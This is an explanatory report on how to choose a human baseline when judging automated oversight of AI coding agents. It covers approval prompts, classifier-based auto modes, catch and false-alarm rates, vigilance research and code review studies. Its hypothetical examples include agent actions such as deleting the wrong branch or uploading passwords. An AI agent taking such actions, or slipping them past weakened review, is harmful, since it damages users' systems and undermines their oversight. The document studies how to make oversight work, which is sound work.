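# Choosing a human baseline for AI oversight when review quality falls with volume

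## Two human baselines for judging automated oversight

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions as well as writing text. It reads files, runs commands, edits code or visits websites, then takes in the result and goes on to the next step. An agent's bad command can delete a database before anyone sees it, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does no harm until someone follows it. Human oversight of an agent means that a person reviews what it proposes or has produced and can stop it.

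People review actions more slowly than agents take them, so developers have begun to hand part of this checking to automated systems, usually a second model that judges the actions of the first. They often defend the change by saying that the automated check stops more harmful actions than the human approver did. Whether that is true depends on which human approver they mean. A developer who gets three requests in a quiet morning is likely to review them more carefully than the same developer would review the two-hundredth request of the day.

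### Where people check an agent

Coding agents are the clearest example of this arrangement. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops and shows the user an approval prompt, a request for permission to take one action, before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In an ordinary example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent asks to run "npm test", which starts a project's test suite. The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts for that command, approve it and let an automated check take over from there, or refuse. Codex, OpenAI's rival agent, combines a sandbox, which sets technical limits on what the agent can access, with an approval policy, which determines when it must ask. Some systems allow more than a yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes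 an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that lets the person change an action's parameters or add context before the action runs.

In current versions of Claude Code, most users no longer start with these prompts. They start in auto mode, the default, in which a classifier model allows or blocks actions in the user's place. The user decides on an action only through escalation, which means sending the action to a human for a decision. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

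The other checkpoint is pull request review, which comes later, when the agent has written its code. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a pull request as a proposal to merge changes from one branch of a codebase into another. Reviewers read and comment on the changed lines, look at the results of automated tests, and ask for revisions or merge the work.

Approval prompts and pull request reviews catch different problems. Someone answering an approval prompt sees a single command before it runs and usually wants to get back to work, while a pull request reviewer sees the accumulated changes and can take time before sending them back. The reviewer won't see a command that wipes a remote server, because it doesn't appear in the changed lines. A subtle security hole in the new code, however, wouldn't stand out in a prompt to save a file.

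### What a reviewer stops and lets through

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 actions to a reviewer in one day, and 10 of them are harmful, such as deleting the wrong branch or uploading a password to a public site. The review load, the number of items a reviewer has to judge in a given period, is 1,000 a day. The base rate, the share of reviewed items that are harmful, is 1%.

Two more rates describe the reviewer. The catch rate is the share of harmful items that the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer stops. They have different denominators, here 10 and 990, and much confusion comes from forgetting it. (Engineers often report the same facts the other way up: the false-negative rate in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is the share of dangerous actions let through, or one minus the catch rate.)

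On average, a reviewer with a 90% catch rate stops nine of the day's ten harmful actions and lets one take effect. A reviewer with a 15% catch rate stops 1.5 and lets 8.5 take effect.

A reviewer can raise the catch rate by refusing more actions, and would reach 100% by refusing everything, but this also raises the false-alarm rate. Even with a false-alarm rate of only 1%, our reviewer with the 90% catch rate would stop about ten of the 990 harmless actions along with nine harmful ones. More than half of the refusals would be mistakes, and the developer whose actions were refused might reasonably conclude that the reviewer was a nuisance.

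Reviewing 1,000 actions takes more than eight hours at thirty seconds each and under an hour and a half at five seconds each. If the load rises tenfold and nothing else changes, the misses also rise tenfold, to 10 a day for the better reviewer and 85 for the worse. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes a constant catch rate, and people watching for rare events tend to detect fewer of them over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

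### Why a 99% approval rate proves little

A reviewer's approval rate is the easiest thing to measure, but a rate near 99% does not necessarily mean the reviewer is rubber-stamping. In the invented queue, 990 of the 1,000 actions deserve approval, so a flawless reviewer would approve exactly 99% of them.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped (of 10) | Harmless actions stopped (of 990) | Approval rate |
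|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99.0% |
| 90% catch rate, no false alarms | 9 | 0 | 99.1% |
| 15% catch rate, 1% false-alarm rate | 1.5 | 9.9 | 98.9% |
| Refuses ten actions at random | 0.1 | 9.9 | 99.0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The reviewer who picks ten actions at random has the same approval rate as the perfect reviewer. The reviewer who misses 85% of the harm has a slightly lower approval rate than either, and so looks stricter.

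A little algebra shows how much an approval rate can establish. Write b for the base rate, c for the catch rate and f for the false-alarm rate. The approval rate A is then

A = 1 − bc − (1 − b)f.

Knowing the approval rate A and even the base rate b still leaves two unknowns, but it does put a ceiling on the catch rate c. The harmful items stopped cannot outnumber all the items stopped, so c can be no higher than (1 − A)/b. With a base rate of 1% and an approval rate of 99.85%, the catch rate is at most 15%, and something is wrong. At the same base rate, an approval rate of 99% gives a ceiling of 100%, which does not limit the catch rate at all.

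In the limiting case, the reviewer approves everything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build, defend and test, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate is not reviewing. That seems right if the operator has seen enough cases for some errors to have appeared. The argument also depends on someone having measured the error rate, which rarely happens for approval prompts.

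Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 97% and infers that many users click through reflexively, while granting that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The concession takes away a good part of the inference: if fewer than 3% of the prompted actions are harmful, a flawless reviewer would approve more than 97% of them. Nor does a high rate need a tired human to produce it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe an automated reviewer at OpenAI that approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%, and a program does not get bored in the afternoon. (Whether all 713 deserved approval is a separate matter.)

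None of this shows that human reviewers are reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent. The approval rate is the same in each case, so someone has to find out what happens to the harmful items to tell these causes apart.

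### The careful reviewer and the actual reviewer

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers who compare a model's results with a human baseline to state how many people took part and what their qualifications were. Its stated reason is that outsiders can hardly interpret a comparison with "experts" without knowing which kind of expert. A human baseline for oversight also needs to specify the reviewers' circumstances, because their performance depends on these as well as on their qualifications.

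The careful-reviewer baseline is the performance of a competent person who has time, information and a short queue, and examines each item. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, lists many of the conditions this requires in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026): a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during oversight, rotation between tasks to prevent habituation (responding less to something because it is repeated), and planted anomalies to keep reviewers attentive. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that the time allowed for a decision must exceed the time a competent reviewer needs.

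The actual-reviewer baseline is how well the actual reviewers perform with their real workload, tools and incentives. An approval prompt may show them a command without showing what it will destroy. The person approving the action is also often waiting for the agent to finish, which is an incentive to approve quickly.

The same developer can supply both baselines on the same day, so the difference between them need not reflect talent. The actual reviewer is not necessarily bad, either. On a team with few prompts and good tools, the two baselines might be nearly the same. The size of the gap in a given workplace is an empirical question.

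When the two baselines differ, the choice between them can reverse the verdict on an automated check. Suppose that in the invented queue the careful reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, the actual reviewer catches 15%, and an automated check catches 80%. The check stops 6.5 more harmful actions a day than the actual reviewer and one fewer than the careful reviewer. A company could accurately report either comparison.

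Anthropic has used both baselines. In its earlier account of auto mode, it wrote that whether the classifier's miss rate was acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against", and conceded that switching to auto mode was arguably a step back for someone who approves every action carefully. When Anthropic later made auto mode the default, it compared the classifier with a typical user clicking through prompts, and reported that the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did.

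### Two comparisons that are easy to mistake for these

One comparison is with no review at all. Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly all permission prompts, and Codex has a similar one called Full Access. The catch rate in these modes is essentially zero, so all ten harmful actions go through, and a check that stopped only one would be an improvement. "Safer than no review" is therefore a weak claim, and it doesn't show how the check compares with either human baseline. It still matters for some users because, as Trębacz and colleagues point out, people frustrated by the prompts may turn the protection off.

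The other baseline is a person and an automated check working together. Its catch rate depends on which actions the person reviews. Suppose each alone catches 90% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent. If the person reviews only what the check has allowed, and the check's refusals stand, a harmful action must get past both, so the pair catches 99%. If the person reviews only what the check has flagged, and may release it, both must recognise a harmful action to stop it, so the pair catches 81%, less than either alone. With the 15% reviewer, the second arrangement catches 13.5%.

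It is optimistic to assume that a human and an automated check judge independently. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against assuming that people and machines do better together, since people may defer to the machine's output or, if the system is opaque, hesitate to overrule it. A test showing that an automated check beats a lone human therefore leaves open whether the check should replace the human or work alongside them.

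### The case for each baseline

The case for using the actual reviewer as the baseline is that this is the person a new system would replace. When a team removes its approval prompts, it loses only the protection its developers were actually providing. In the invented queue, rejecting the 80% check because it falls short of the careful reviewer, a standard that nobody currently meets, would keep the 15% reviewer in place and let through 6.5 more harmful actions a day. However, the employer or vendor is partly responsible for how well the actual reviewer performs. A company that floods its users with trivial prompts will wear down their attention, and may then find that almost any automated check compares well with them. The comparison would be accurate, but it would leave out the option of sending fewer and better prompts.

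The argument for the careful reviewer is that people who are told a human approves an automated system's actions expect that human to pay attention. EDPS observes that both the organisations that deploy automated systems and the people affected by them may assume that human operators will inevitably detect any anomaly. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes a "human in the loop" as a politically reassuring safeguard that is fast becoming the default in US public-sector policy. If a system was permitted because of that reassurance, a replacement that only outperforms an inattentive approver does not provide the oversight the public expected. One objection is that nobody can carefully review 1,000 actions a day, at least not in normal working hours. That objection is weaker where decisions are few and the potential damage is great.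 Anthropic itself still recommends that users personally review the agent's actions in such cases, naming high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

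## Why people miss more during long, repetitive monitoring

Psychologists began to study long watches because British airborne radar observers in the Second World War missed more German submarines as a patrol went on, despite long training and strong reasons to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. His experiments and the hundreds that followed explain part of the gap between the careful reviewer and the actual reviewer, though probably less of it than people tend to assume.

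### Mackworth's clock test

In the test Mackworth published in 1948, a pointer moved round a plain white face, one step a second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the observer had to report it. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes. That is 12 in 1,200 movements, a base rate of 1%, which happens to match that of the invented queue of agent actions.

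Observers missed more skips after the first half-hour and for the rest of the session. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US review of research on people who keep watch, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after 30 minutes, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 later studies of simple visual signals and found similar timing, with the loss essentially complete after about 35 minutes. The loss was small for static signals, such as a spot of light, and larger for moving ones, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes.

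A half-hour break restored performance completely. In another version of the test, observers also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but they improved sharply after the message. In a third version, Mackworth told observers that an aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then. The warning made no difference. Observers could evidently still see the skips, since they saw them again after a break, but a briefing at the start wasn't enough to keep them watching.

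The decline is moderate. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces early curves from three laboratories, for sessions of up to two hours. Detections fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two. A reviewer who started at 90% and lost 20 percentage points would catch seven harmful actions in ten instead of nine. That loss matters, but it would not by itself take the reviewer in the invented queue from 90% to 15%.

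### Criterion, sensitivity and lapses

Since the early 1960s psychologists have analysed these misses with signal detection theory. In this theory, each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is harmful. A command that deletes a folder gives more evidence than one that lists its contents. But the folder may hold only temporary files, and an innocent-looking installation may fetch malware, so harmless and harmful actions overlap in the evidence they give. The theory models the evidence from each group as a bell curve. The reviewer sets a cutoff and refuses any item whose evidence is above it.

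Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who can see what a command will destroy should have a higher d′ than one who sees only the command. The criterion is the position of the cutoff. If k is the cutoff's distance above the centre of the harmless curve, then

catch rate = Φ(d′ − k)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−k)

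where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x.

A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a cutoff of 1, halfway between the two centres, catches 84% of harmful actions and refuses 16% of harmless ones. If the reviewer starts to demand more evidence and moves the cutoff to 3.1, the catch rate drops to 13.6% and the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, although the reviewer can tell harmful from harmless just as well as before. Psychologists call this a stricter or more conservative criterion, which is a confusing name here because the reviewer lets more actions through. If the cutoff stays at 1 and d′ halves instead, the catch rate falls to 50% while the false-alarm rate stays at 16%.

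Reviewers can also stop paying attention altogether. During a lapse, a reviewer's answer doesn't depend on the item on the screen, and a reviewer who has learned that nearly everything is harmless will usually approve. The table gives one example of each cause, chosen so that all three produce the same catch rate. The last row assumes that the reviewer approves everything during a lapse.

| Reviewer | d′ | Cutoff | Items met during a lapse | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
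|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 0% | 84% | 16% |
| Stricter criterion | 2 | 2 | 0% | 50% | 2% |
| Lower sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 0% | 50% | 16% |
| Frequent lapses | 2 | 1 | 41% | 50% | 9% |

The catch rate alone cannot distinguish the last three reviewers, which is why Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, object to studies that measure nothing else. Even the two rates together can mislead, because the standard formula for d′ assumes that the reviewer attends to every item. For the reviewer with frequent lapses, it gives a d′ of about 1.3, which makes lapses of attention look like a loss of discernment.

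Of the three, only the criterion is one a reviewer might have good reason to change. With a cutoff of 1, the reviewer in the invented queue stops about eight of the ten harmful actions but also 157 of the 990 harmless ones. With a cutoff of 3.1, the reviewer stops between one and two harmful actions and about one harmless action. If every mistake counts equally, raising the cutoff reduces the reviewer's mistakes from about 159 a day to 10.

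Whether that is an improvement depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, with b again the base rate. The theory implies that the reviewer does best to refuse an action with evidence x whenever

b/(1 − b) × exp(d′x − d′²/2) > F/M.

With a base rate of 1% and a d′ of 2, the cutoff of 1 is right for someone for whom a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the cutoff of 3.1 is right if a miss is only one and a half times as bad. A needless refusal immediately stalls a developer's task, while a leaked password may never harm the developer. The developer could therefore drift from the first cutoff towards the second without being tired.

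### The dispute over what declines

Psychologists have argued about these causes for sixty years. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity in a task with a much higher rate of responses. By 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had concluded that a stricter criterion almost always explained part of the fall in detections and often all of it. Parasuraman and Davies then narrowed the sensitivity loss to tasks in which items arrive every 2.5 seconds or faster and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

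See and colleagues reopened the question in 1995 with a meta-analysis of 42 studies covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they calculated the effect as the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch, divided by the unexplained variation in the scores. The average effect was 0.73. According to *The vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, including many outside the narrow class that Parasuraman and Davies had defined.

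Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected in 2016 that much of this loss could be an artefact. Most vigilance tasks are so easy that observers raise hardly any false alarms, and a rate near zero can't measurably fall. Suppose an observer has a d′ of 4 and moves the cutoff from 3 to 4 during the session. The catch rate drops from 84% to 50%. The true false-alarm rate also drops, from 0.13% to 0.003%, but in blocks of 200 harmless items the researcher will most likely count no false alarms in either. A rate of zero would make d′ infinite, so the researcher has to substitute a small value, say 0.25%, in both blocks. The calculated d′ then falls from 3.8 to 2.8, even though only the cutoff has moved.

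Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words were everyday objects. Another group also saw occasional lures, the names of animals without four legs, which are easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers compared responses to targets and lures alone, people's criterion for reporting a target had become stricter over time, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from lures, had not fallen.

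Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that scarce false alarms distort estimates of both the criterion and sensitivity, so they give no reason to prefer one explanation. They also argued that the lure task was too unlike an ordinary vigilance task to test the claim. The reply has some force, because Thomson and colleagues had shown how a false sensitivity loss can arise, but not that every reported loss is false.

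Catch rate and false-alarm rate are only two numbers, too few to estimate sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guesses separately. Varying the strength of the signals partly solves this problem. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used this method with 99 young adults and analysed the curve showing the share of "yes" answers at each strength. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, lower sensitivity flattens it, and lapses lower its top because an inattentive observer misses even obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani compared the start and end of the watch and found evidence for all three.

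Later work with the same method has given less support to the sensitivity explanation. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise online with 129 people. It found decisive evidence of more frequent lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only "anecdotal" evidence, the weakest grade, of lower sensitivity. In 2022, Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a large existing dataset and found that lapses better explained an apparent loss of sensitivity. A 2023 study by Gyles and colleagues also pointed to the criterion and lapses.

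In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025), 56 people watched a stream of pictures for ones that stayed on the screen slightly too long. As time passed, their sensitivity fell and their criterion became stricter. On present evidence, sensitivity can fall in some tasks, but a stricter criterion seems to account for most of the fall in catch rates.

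Most of these experiments used lights, tones or shapes, but someone approving commands has to read. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley used a somewhat more similar task in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. They asked 180 people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Participants saw four three-digit numbers every 1.5 seconds and pressed a key if they judged that the numbers together indicated malicious activity, which tended to produce values above 500.

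The estimated share of items that participants saw during a lapse rose from 5% in the first four minutes of a 12-minute session to 7% in the last four. But participants also got better at estimating the averages, which partly offset the increase in lapses. The catch rate fell by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change. However, the session was short, and one display in five was malicious, far more than someone approving agent actions would normally see.

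### Rare harm and familiar prompts

A reviewer's catch rate can be low even if it doesn't fall during the session, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with people searching pictures for tools among other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

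*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from Wolfe's group that explains the effect. In this model, when targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one and give up the search sooner, but their ability to recognise a target stays the same. For an approver, the equivalent of giving up sooner would be reading the first few words of a long command and pressing "yes".

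The low-prevalence effect depends on how rare harm is, and the vigilance decrement depends on how long the person has been watching, but the two may be connected. Practice sessions usually contain many targets, so observers begin the real task expecting too many and gradually lower their expectations. Angus Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and concluded that this adjustment was a major reason why observers' criteria for reporting a target become stricter over a session. Expectations also persist. The National Academies review cites several studies in which people who had first practised with frequent targets later detected more than people who had practised with rare ones, whatever the rate in the later test.

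If Craig is right, part of the decline seen in the laboratory comes from people learning the base rate. Developers who have used a coding agent for months already know it, so their catch rate could be poor all day without falling, and a manager who looked only for a decline would find nothing wrong. Catch rates can be very low. In one undercover operation cited by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, airport baggage screeners failed to detect more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives.

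The more often people see the same warning, the more they habituate to it, even if the appearances are hours apart. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped markedly by the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repeats. It fell less for warnings that changed their appearance. The weaker brain response suggests that people begin to take in less of a warning very early, though it doesn't show that they make wrong decisions as a result.

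Habituation and the vigilance decrement overlap. Jane Mackworth proposed in the late 1960s that habituation to the stream of harmless events was itself a cause of the decrement. The distinction still matters in practice. Rest restored performance in the clock test, but a break doesn't make a repeated prompt less familiar. A developer who sees five identical prompts spread over a day may also have stopped reading them, even though they aren't monitoring continuously.

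### Radiologists, baggage screeners and judges

The largest test of the vigilance decrement outside the laboratory comes from breast screening. In England, two specialists independently read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Both normally work through a batch in the same order, so if they tire towards the end, the same women's mammograms are read by two tired specialists.

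*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether reversing the order for one reader in half of the batches would prevent this. A woman at the end of one reader's batch would be at the start of the other's, so the pair should catch more cancers between them. The randomised trial covered 46 screening centres, 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. The detection rate was 0.88% with reversed order and 0.87% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

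Reversing the order would help only if readers got worse during a batch, and apparently they did not. A reader was about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case as in the first. But the share of women a reader recalled fell from 6.4% for the first case to 4.6% for the 40th. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer, so the drop was largely in false alarms.

Two features of the trial are reasons for caution. A typical batch covered 35 women and took less than half an hour to read, and the decline seen in the laboratory takes about half an hour to become complete. In 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, although reversing the order also made no difference in the 16 centres where that decision was hidden.

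In 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied longer sessions by joining batches when a reader had taken no break of 20 minutes or more between them. This let them follow readers through as many as 200 cases, which took most readers more than two hours. They also counted cancers found within three years of screening, which raised the base rate to about 1%. Again they found no significant fall in detection. Between the start and the 200th case, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

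The data behind "no significant fall" rule out a collapse in detection but not a modest decline. The researchers estimated the change in the odds of detection for every five further cases. Compounded over 200 cases, the confidence interval on that estimate runs from about a fifth fewer cancers detected to 3% more.

A stricter criterion for recall would explain most of this pattern. English readers recall women on slight evidence, so when they require slightly more, they mainly stop recalling healthy women. In an observational study of 148 radiologists in Norway, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues compare with their own, the same shift did reduce detections. Over the first 100 cases, radiologists made 10 fewer false recalls and found 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, a relative drop in detection of about 5%. Deciding whether 50 fewer false recalls are worth one missed cancer requires weighing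 the harm of each error, which can't be done just by knowing how tired the radiologists were.

Other field studies are few and small. A wartime report on radar operators found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 air traffic operators did not. Airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks detected as many simulated threats as colleagues limited to the usual 20 minutes, but a decline did appear when the images came at a high rate.

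People who argue that decisions deteriorate through the day often cite *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which reported that the share of favourable rulings by Israeli parole boards fell from about 65% to nearly zero over each session, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. This is weak evidence that judgement declines, because the order of cases was not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came at the end of a session. Glöckner later showed that part of the pattern could arise if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, since favourable rulings take longer.

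The English researchers could check for this kind of problem because, in half the batches, the two readers worked in opposite orders. The parole study also has no record of which decisions were correct, so nobody could calculate a catch rate from it, even if hunger or fatigue did make the judges refuse more.

### From the clock test to the approval prompt

An approval prompt differs from Mackworth's clock in ways that should help the reviewer. A prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, while a skip of the clock's pointer is gone within a second or two. The reviewer also controls the pace, and commands vary more than the pointer's steps. Teichner noted that more complex monitoring tasks tend to show less decline. Reviewing 1,000 actions over an eight-hour day means one every 29 seconds, much slower than the one every 2.5 seconds that Parasuraman and Davies associated with lower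 sensitivity. A developer who lets prompts pile up and then clears fifty in two minutes loses most of these advantages.

Variety and complexity also limit the decline in the catch rate more than they raise the overall rate. The National Academies review describes experiments in which people monitored up to 36 sources at once for several hours. Their performance hardly declined, but they missed many signals throughout.

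Treating developers like radiologists would be a mistake. Screening readers in England have specialist qualifications, must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and regularly audit their own results. They sit down specifically to read mammograms, whereas the prompt interrupts a developer's work. The closest parallel to developers in Mackworth's experiments may be the observers who did worse while they waited for a telephone call.

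Radiologists can also speed up with little harm, perhaps because experts take in much of a mammogram at first glance. In Norway, where readers spent less time on each case, faster reading accounted for an estimated 17% of the fall in detections. Someone who spends less and less time on each shell command may be getting more skilled or may have stopped reading, and the timings alone aren't enough to tell which. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues warn against assuming that their results hold for other kinds of monitoring.

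The stricter criterion probably carries over best to approval prompts, because it requires only that harm be rare and that reviewers have a reason to avoid false alarms, and both are true of approval prompts. Lapses very likely carry over too, as does the lack of feedback. Mackworth found that telling observers how they were doing could reduce or remove the decline, but an approver may never learn that a command was harmful. A half-hour timetable for the decline carries over much less well, because it comes from continuous watching and most approvers answer prompts between other tasks. Developers block fewer of an agent's actions in long coding sessions, and reviewers have become more willing to approve agents' pull requests, but refusals would also fall if the agents were making fewer mistakes.

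## How much careful code review catches

The careful reviewer in the invented queue stops 90% of harmful actions, a figure that is also invented. The longest record of what careful reviewers catch comes from software, where, since the 1970s, companies have counted the defects that reviewers find. A programmer reading slowly and alone finds somewhat more than half of the defects in a piece of code. Trained teams that inspected the design and then the code have found between two thirds and four fifths of the defects. When researchers planted a less familiar kind of security flaw, only about one reviewer in five noticed it.

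### Formal inspection

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes an IBM inspection procedure for about four people with fixed roles: a trained moderator, the designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester. Each first studies the material alone, at about 125 lines of code an hour. They then meet, and one of them, usually the programmer, paraphrases the code for the others at about 150 lines an hour, covering every branch at least once. When someone spots an error, the moderator records it and the group moves on without discussing how to fix it. If the repairs change more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

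At those speeds, four people spend a combined total of about 59 hours on 1,000 lines, not counting repairs. Fagan also limited sessions to two hours, with at most two a day, because teams found fewer errors after two hours and recovered after doing different work, much as Mackworth's observers did after a break.

Fagan's "error detection efficiency" is the same measure as the catch rate. At Aetna, an American insurer, inspections of a 4,439-line program found 38 errors per 1,000 lines. Testing found another eight per 1,000 lines, and six months of use revealed no more. The inspections had therefore caught 38 of every 46 known errors, which Fagan gives as 82%. For a systems program, which is software that runs the computer, the share was about two thirds. Both figures combine the design and code inspections, and one inspection alone would catch less.

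These catch rates are also likely to be too high, because the total leaves out errors that nobody has found. If the Aetna program contained another ten errors per 1,000 lines that nobody found, the inspections caught 38 out of 56, or 68%. Any catch rate calculated from ordinary software has this weakness.

### Reading speed

Formal inspection never became the norm in industry. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) reports that developers and organisations complained about the time and cost. Many teams instead use what *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) calls modern code review, which is informal, tool-based and routine, such as pull request review. Nobody reads the code aloud or sets the pace, so each reviewer decides how fast to go.

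Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found that reading speed affected the share of defects that programmers removed, even after allowing for differences in ability. Their data covered two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers review their own work and log their time and every defect they find. At 200 lines an hour or less, programmers found nearly two thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. A later analysis of data from courses in the same method, *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), found a lower figure for designs, 53%.

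These programmers were checking their own code, so they knew what it was supposed to do but could easily repeat the misunderstanding that had caused a bug. Around 40% of the coding defects recorded in such courses are syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which the computer would have reported anyway. The catch rate could be quite different for the subtler defects that pull request reviewers are meant to find.

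At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour, a 400-line change takes two hours to review, but many reviews are much quicker. One developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said race conditions, bugs that appear only when two operations happen to run in an unlucky order, are "borderline impossible to catch on the fly". The developer thought nobody would find one in three minutes, which is enough time to review ten lines at the recommended speed.

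The right inspection speed depends on the code. Aetna's team inspected its code at 539 lines an hour, more than three times the speed Fagan gives for systems programs, and still had the better catch rate. Business software like Aetna's is usually easier to follow than systems programs.

### The Cisco study

The best-known advice about the size of a change comes from a study at Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product over ten months. The data cover 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code, according to SmartBear's account in CM Crossroads. SmartBear made the review tool that Cisco used and analysed the results, so it had a commercial interest in concluding that lightweight review with a tool works well. It has since used the study to advertise the tool.

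Reviewers found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines once a review covered more than 200 lines. SmartBear recommends 200 lines as a good limit and 400 as the maximum. It also recommends reviewing no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. It suggests that anyone who reviews more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code. The average review in the study covered 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, although a few very large changes could have raised that average.

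SmartBear counted as a defect any code change that would not have happened without the review. This definition is broad, and the counts don't give a catch rate because nobody knew how many defects the reviewers had missed. Suppose a reviewer always catches 60% of defects. In a new 100-line feature with five defects, the reviewer finds three, or 30 per 1,000 lines. A 1,000-line change that mostly renames things might contain ten defects, of which the reviewer finds six, or 6 per 1,000 lines. Defects found per line fall by four fifths even though the reviewer catches the same share of them.

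In about 15% of the reviews in SmartBear's data, the code's author had added explanatory notes beforehand, and the reviewers found hardly any defects. The notes might have made the reviewers less careful, or the authors might have found and fixed their own mistakes while writing them. After reading 300 of these reviews, SmartBear concluded that the authors had fixed their mistakes. It therefore took a low defect count as evidence of good code in these reviews, but as evidence of poor reviewing in the large ones. Both interpretations may be right, but SmartBear checked only the first in this way.

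Kemerer and Paulk measured the share of defects removed, and their results support the advice to read slowly. The evidence for an exact limit of 200 or 400 lines is much weaker.

### Planted security flaws

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown defects by planting defects themselves. In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. Of the reviewers, 105 had at least three years' professional experience. They all knew the study was about code review but not that it was about security.

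Each reviewer read code containing one of two flaws, both caused by a failure to check user input. In one, the program copied an employee number straight into a database query, so an attacker could type in extra instructions for the database. This flaw, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks. In the other, an employee could buy a negative number of days off and receive money instead of paying. Of the 80 reviewers shown the SQL injection flaw, 52 (65%) found it, compared with 14 of the 66 (21%) shown the other flaw.

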